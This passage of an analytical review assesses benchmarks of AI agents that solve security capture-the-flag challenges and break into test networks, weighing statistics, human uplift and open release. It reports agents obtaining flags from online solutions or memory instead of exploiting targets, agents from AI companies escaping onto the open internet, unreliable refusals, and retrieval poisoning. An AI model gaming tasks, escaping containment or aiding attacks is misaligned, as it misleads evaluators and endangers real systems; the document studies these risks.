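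The paper also reports that CRAKEN solves 25–30% more attack techniques than earlier agents, as classified by MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue. This figure counts a technique again for each solved challenge that involves it, so it measures largely the same thing as the solve rate. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default CRAKEN and D-CIPHER each covered 15 distinct techniques.

### Is 22% better than 19%?

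Shao and colleagues present CRAKEN's 22.0% as a three-point improvement on the 19.0% scored by the standard version of D-CIPHER, a difference of only six challenges (44 to 38). D-CIPHER also scored 22.0% when run without its auto-prompter.

The standard error of a solve rate *p* on *n* challenges is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 challenges, it is 2.8 percentage points for a solve rate of 19% and 2.9 for 22%. If the agents had faced separate sets of challenges, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 2.9²), or about 4 points, which is more than the 3-point difference between the two rates.

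Both agents faced the same challenges, however, so a paired comparison is more precise. It considers only the challenges that one agent solved and the other missed. The CRAKEN paper lists the results needed for this comparison for its default version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both agents solved 33 challenges, CRAKEN alone solved 9 and D-CIPHER alone solved 5. Pairing reduces the standard error to about 1.9 points, but the difference between the agents is only 2 points. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42% of the time.

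The paper has no such list for the graph-based version, but its category scores limit how statistically significant the gain could be. A net gain of six would pass the usual 5% threshold only if CRAKEN had solved everything D-CIPHER did plus six more. CRAKEN solved one fewer reverse engineering challenge than D-CIPHER, so at best it solved seven challenges that D-CIPHER missed and missed one that D-CIPHER solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

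The same test gives stronger evidence of a difference between D-CIPHER and EnIGMA. Of the 21 challenges that only one of the two agents solved, D-CIPHER solved 16 and EnIGMA solved 5. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the test can't show whether the design or a newer version of Claude was responsible.

A proper paired test would use the same model version, budget, number of attempts and scoring rules for both agents, and publish the result for every challenge. It would also repeat each run several times, because model output is partly random and an agent may solve a challenge once and miss it the next time. For example, "Smug-dino" counts among CRAKEN's gains over D-CIPHER, yet GPT-4 had often solved it with the simple baseline agent. Repetition would also help avoid mistaking a lucky version of an agent for a better one.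 The six versions of CRAKEN that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 18.2%, slightly below D-CIPHER.

In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that assessment methods often could not be compared.

### CTFTiny and the effect of sampling settings

Repeated runs on 200 challenges are expensive, so for the August 2025 study Shao and colleagues selected 50 of them as a smaller test set, CTFTiny. They estimated each challenge's difficulty from how many of 12 earlier D-CIPHER and CRAKEN set-ups had solved it, and aimed to avoid trivial or nearly impossible ones.

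Seven models were tested with D-CIPHER on CTFTiny, counting only first attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 challenges, Gemini 2.5 Flash 32, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24, GPT-4.1 20, Qwen 3 14, DeepSeek V3 11 and Llama 4 Maverick 4. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the challenge "unlimited subway". These scores are not comparable with those on the full benchmark, which contains many more challenges that no agent had solved. With D-CIPHER, GPT-4.1 scored 40% on CTFTiny but 13.5% on the full benchmark.

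The team then varied three settings: temperature, which controls how randomly each word is chosen; top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely words, with 1.0 meaning no restriction; and a length limit in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Claude 4 Sonnet did best with a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers suggest that randomness helps strong models explore.

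Those three values are also D-CIPHER's defaults, and Claude's peak was 38 solves in every test. The three peaks therefore appear to be one result counted three times, and a single lucky run could explain them all. For top-p values from 0.25 to 0.85, Claude solved 32 to 34 challenges. GPT-4.1's score barely changed with temperature or top-p, but it fell from 20 to 10 when the token limit rose to 8,192, which is harder to attribute to luck. The researchers think longer output may distract the model, though a higher limit does not force it to write more.

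### Grading partial progress

A solve rate gives no credit to an agent that finds the weakness but fails to exploit it. CTFJudge, also from the August 2025 study, tries to measure such progress. It summarises an expert's writeup and the agent's log as steps, and a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares the two. The model scores the agent on its understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance, method of exploitation, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index is the weighted average of these scores:

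CCI = *w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*₆*F*₆

Each *F* is a score, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Shao and colleagues weighted the scores equally, so each counts for a sixth of the total.

Failed runs scored almost as well as successful ones on reconnaissance and understanding the vulnerability, but much worse on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. This suggests that agents often see what is wrong with a program but can't turn it into a working attack. However, the log may show whether the agent succeeded, which could influence the grades.

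Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average index than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it solved eight fewer challenges. The researchers interpret the higher index as a sign of more structured reasoning. But the index measures similarity to one expert's solution, so an agent that finds a different route to the flag may score lower. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first, but the judge was a model from the same family, and the main text reports no check of its grades against human graders.

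CTFJudge also classified why agents failed. Gaps in knowledge were the most common reason, and poor delegation was among the rarest. Retrieval should help with missing knowledge, so CRAKEN's small overall gain is more surprising.

### Later scores on NYU CTF Bench

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) reported much higher scores after testing four newer models with the baseline agent, D-CIPHER and their own framework. CyberEvolver diagnoses each failed attempt and rewrites the agent's instructions, tools and reference material before trying again.

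| Model | Baseline agent, 4 attempts | D-CIPHER, 4 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.4% | 42.2% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.2% | 26.6% | 35.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.9% | 27.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.7% | 20.8% | 29.2% |

D-CIPHER beat the baseline agent with all four models, by 3.1 to 8.4 points. This is better evidence for its design than the original comparison with EnIGMA, because an outside team ran both agents with the same models and number of attempts. D-CIPHER may still have used more compute, since its default settings allow many more rounds than the baseline agent's 30.

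The extra attempts explain only part of CyberEvolver's lead. With Kimi-K2.5, the simple agent it starts from solved 30.4% of challenges in one attempt and 39.6% in sixteen, still 15 points below CyberEvolver. The choice of model also made a large difference. With Kimi-K2.5, the simple agent solved more in one attempt than D-CIPHER did in four with any of the other three models.

Fan and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 200 challenges, but most of their percentages fit a total of 192, so they may have left some out. Contamination may also have raised the scores. But all four models tested are open, and GPT-5.5's result on Cybench suggests that the strongest proprietary models would score higher here too.

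## What the results show about AI-enabled misuse

High solve rates are only indirect evidence that language models make attacks easier. For them to support that conclusion, the agents must have solved the challenges through skill, and that skill must add to what people can already do and work on real systems. The evidence for the first condition is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

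### How six recent models got their flags

For the August 2026 audit, Milner and colleagues ran six of the strongest models then available on 240 challenges. The challenges came from CTFTiny, Cybench, a HackTheBox set and InterCode-CTF, whose 100 challenges are relatively easy. Every run used the D-CIPHER framework, and the researchers merged the actions of its planner and executors into one timeline.

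Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately labelled each step with a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness. They also looked for the first step that actually exploited the target. The researchers treated a solve as genuine only if the target itself, rather than an outside source, revealed the flag after that step.

These are the median results across the six models, based on Claude's labels.

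| Test set | Runs that recovered the flag | Recovered flags that followed a real exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| HackTheBox | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

A year earlier, the best model had solved 76% of CTFTiny with the same framework. The Cybench figure is surprisingly low, given that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of that set in Kassianik and colleagues' tests. The $3 limit on each run may explain part of the gap, and some targets may have been unreachable. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target website, so it found the organisers' solution online and copied the flag. In an InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it needed, called the challenge well known and produced the flag without it.

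Such cases were uncommon. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them after executing an attack. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out the flag in its reasoning. Of the remaining 171 flags, which had neither kind of support, the agent read an exposed flag in 151 cases, and only 17 involved memory or an outside source.

Reading an exposed flag is somewhat relevant to misuse, because real intruders also look for passwords left in files. But it doesn't demonstrate the harder skill the challenge was meant to test.

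When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 points. (The paper gives these as percentages, but its totals fit only if they are percentage points.) The drop varied more by test set, from 11.4 points on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. The ranking of the models also changed, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Raw flag counts may therefore give a reasonable idea of what current models can do but be a poor guide to which model is the most capable.

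At least one model recovered the flag in 196 challenges. In 40.3% of these, some recoveries followed an attack and others did not. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models, so removing a few faulty challenges would not fix this problem.

The audit does not cover the earlier runs that produced the scores of 5% to 22% on NYU CTF Bench. Its results on CTFTiny, which is drawn from that benchmark, are somewhat reassuring, because only 8.6% of the recovered flags lacked support. But the audited models were much newer, and older models may have reached their flags differently.

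### Do models make people better at hacking?

A model that can solve a security challenge on its own does not necessarily make its user more dangerous, because a skilled user might have solved it without the model and an unskilled user might not know what to ask. The closest evidence from Shao's group on this question comes from the 2025 CSAW contest for people working with language models.

In the competition's main track, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. They could steer a model by hand, build an agent that worked without further help, or combine the two. The organisers gave teams the correct flags to check their answers against, so logs were essential to prove that a team had solved a challenge. In one rejected entry, a script carried out several real steps of a cryptographic attack and then printed a flag that someone had typed into the code. Xi and colleagues' results cover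 the 22 teams with at least one valid solve.

| Way of working | Teams | Mean solved | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the model | 17 | 2.7 | 2 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 9 | 5–9 |

The mean for the 17 hand-steered teams may be slightly too low. The paper's counts for each challenge add up to 54 solves for these teams, or 3.2 per team.

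Even with that correction, the agent and hybrid teams did better on average. But there were only five of them, so one unusually strong team could change that result. The best hand-steered team solved eight challenges, more than either team with an autonomous agent.

The teams also chose how to work. A team that can build an agent probably has more programming and security experience, and might have won with any method. The scoring rules offered bonus credit for autonomous work, which may have attracted the more ambitious teams. Xi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against treating the higher scores as an effect of autonomy.

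The results also leave out most of the 75 teams that registered. Of these, 38 took part, and 16 of those had no valid solve. If some of the 16 tried to build agents and failed, the average of 5.5 makes agents look more effective than they were.

Most importantly, every team used a model, so the contest can compare ways of using AI but can't show how many challenges the same people would have solved without it. To measure that, researchers would need to randomly assign people of similar experience to work with or without a model, on the same challenges and for the same time. The result would still apply only to puzzles, not to real attacks.

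GPT-5.2 classified 48 conversations from the hand-steered teams by how participants used the models, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked. In 29 conversations, the participant left the problem-solving to the model, usually after fewer than two exchanges. Only seven were real collaborations, and these averaged about ten exchanges. The short conversations could mean that a novice can leave the whole job to a model, or that the challenge was easy. Thirteen of the 17 teams solved the same introductory cryptography problem. But three of the five binary exploitation challenges were not solved by any of the 22 teams, however they worked.

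A separate track for beginners provides slight evidence that building an agent no longer takes much expertise. All 18 teams submitted valid work, and 17 used a simple single-agent loop. However, the teams had five weeks, recorded demonstrations and an instructor's help, and the organisers had chosen five challenges they already knew ChatGPT could solve.

Refusals might limit what a malicious user gets from a model, but in the February 2024 study, Shao and colleagues found that refusals did not reliably hold. The NYU CTF Bench team saw no refusals.

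### From puzzles to real systems

Udeshi told NYU Tandon that CTFs are simulations rather than true real-world problems. But he argued that an agent able to solve them could do other security work, such as checking real systems for weaknesses, and could try hundreds of approaches on its own. Two studies from 2026 tested agents in settings closer to a real break-in.

Real attackers often have to choose a target. When Rani and colleagues gave agents 40 vulnerable web services at once, the six models found correct flags for only 5 to 11 of them. The main results do not include runs on the same services one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from choosing targets rather than from the challenges themselves.

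The same team also built two small networks, each with an internal server hidden behind a public website. To get every flag, an agent had to break into the website, find the server from inside and attack it too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each found two of the five flags, and the other four models found one each. All six got started but mostly missed the later stages.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Fudan University, described in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. One part used 15 real web applications with 110 known flaws. The agent received only a web address and had to find and exploit as many flaws as it could. The other part used eight imitation company networks with 156 internal machines. The agent started from a single entry point and had to spread to other machines, for instance by finding passwords or gaining administrator rights. Only 43 machines were on an attack path,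 and the rest were decoys. Some networks also had antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity.

The researchers checked each success directly. For example, an agent had to retrieve a random string stored in a database to prove that it had broken in.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best, exploiting 16.1% of the web flaws and completing 31.7% of the network tasks on average over three attempts. The other five systems averaged 3% to 15% on the web flaws and 6% to 15% on the network tasks. The researchers excluded 12 trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 stopped for safety reasons, so its network score covers only the trials in which it proceeded. A user who encountered those refusals would have completed fewer tasks than the score suggests.

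GPT-5.5's scores are far below the 94.1% it reached on Cybench. The two tests used different software and budgets, so realism may not explain the whole gap, but the agents' failures suggest that it matters. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two steps from an application's front page and 11% of those six steps away. On the networks, agents wasted effort on machines with no weakness. In one case they broke into a company wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that would have let them go further. They also repeatedly set off decoys designed to expose intruders.

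Help from a person could make up for some of these weaknesses. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which pages had flaws and of what type, its web score rose to 33.0%. When they gave it details of the vulnerabilities in the networks, its network score rose to 46.3%.

The share of flaws found may also understate the danger, because an attacker does not need to find them all. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web flaws, spread across 12 of the 15 applications. Not every flaw gives an attacker control of a system, and the researchers planted 36 of the 110 themselves. Still, finding flaws in most of the applications is more worrying than the 16.1% figure suggests.

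Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. But during the tests, the agents found flaws outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI.

Other signs suggest that the skill carries over to real software. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, said in an interview for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that AI developers had found thousands of bugs with their models and lacked the capacity to verify or fix them. He also described a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that people had overlooked for years. In March 2026, however, he thought that AI was still better at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks that get past modern protections, and he expected that to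 change within six months to a year. This is one expert's account, not a published count.

Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies hacked their way onto the open internet in the few months before September. These incidents are evidence that agents can get past real defences. They are weaker evidence about misuse, because the agents belonged to the companies developing them and criminals were not using them.

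### The dispute over open release

Shao and his co-authors publish most of what they build, including NYU CTF Bench, the software from the February 2024 study, and CRAKEN's library of writeups and attack scripts.

Shao and colleagues argue for openness most clearly in the CRAKEN paper, where they write that open development helps well-intentioned people understand the risks and use agents to find and fix flaws. They admit that CRAKEN's improved ability to exploit flaws raises further concerns about misuse, and they warn that someone might manipulate the agent through the documents it retrieves.

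In the benchmark paper, Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that the same technology can serve defence and attack. They write that it could be used to create malware and deceive victims, that the law is struggling to keep up, and that the models' willingness to attempt every challenge could be misused. According to NYU Tandon, the EnIGMA researchers informed Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI of their results.

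Shao made all of these ethics statements jointly with his co-authors. In the NYU Tandon article, Shao himself discusses only the technical set-up, not release or policy.

Attackers can download the same agents as defenders, and they may benefit more quickly. A defender who finds a flaw has to repair it and get the repair to everyone who uses the software, whereas an attacker can exploit the flaw immediately. A public benchmark can also help someone train a model to attack. Shao and colleagues suggest that models could attempt the challenges repeatedly and learn from their successes, though they present this as a way to improve reasoning.

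Withholding D-CIPHER or CRAKEN would probably do little to stop an attacker who already had a strong model. The best results in the Fudan tests came from a general-purpose coding agent with common security tools, not from a specialised research framework. On NYU CTF Bench, too, a better model often made more difference than a better framework.

But the same reasoning weakens the case that the agents help defenders. If a strong model with ordinary software can already find flaws, defenders don't need CRAKEN either. The group's CTF experiments also tested only whether agents could exploit flaws, not repair them. There is better support for the argument that openness helps people understand the risks. Lee and colleagues could check the benchmark for broken challenges and signs of memorisation because it was public, and Fan and colleagues could test D-CIPHER independently with newer models.

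Security experts disagree about the wider danger, though those quoted by CyberScoop, the news site that published both articles, were not discussing research agents. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Otto that AI had created "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". He reasons that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and that speed increases this advantage. Mandia now runs a company that builds AI agents for breaking into networks, so he has both direct experience of the technology and a commercial interest in it.

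Stamos is particularly concerned about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expects ordinary teenagers to have the abilities of elite researchers once these models match the leading American systems. If he is right, a freely available framework would become more useful to attackers, because they could combine it with a model whose developer cannot monitor them or cut off their access.

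The experts in Johnson's article take the risks seriously but consider them manageable. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. He accepts that these measures will reduce speed and capability somewhat. Ciaran Martin, who led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the swarm would survive or how it would evade the police.

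Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, rejected the idea that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need extremely expensive specialised computers. This is a strong argument against fears of a runaway system, but a weaker one against the danger Stamos describes, in which people deliberately run open models on hardware they control. Hartman's safeguards are similarly limited, since someone planning an attack has no reason to install them.
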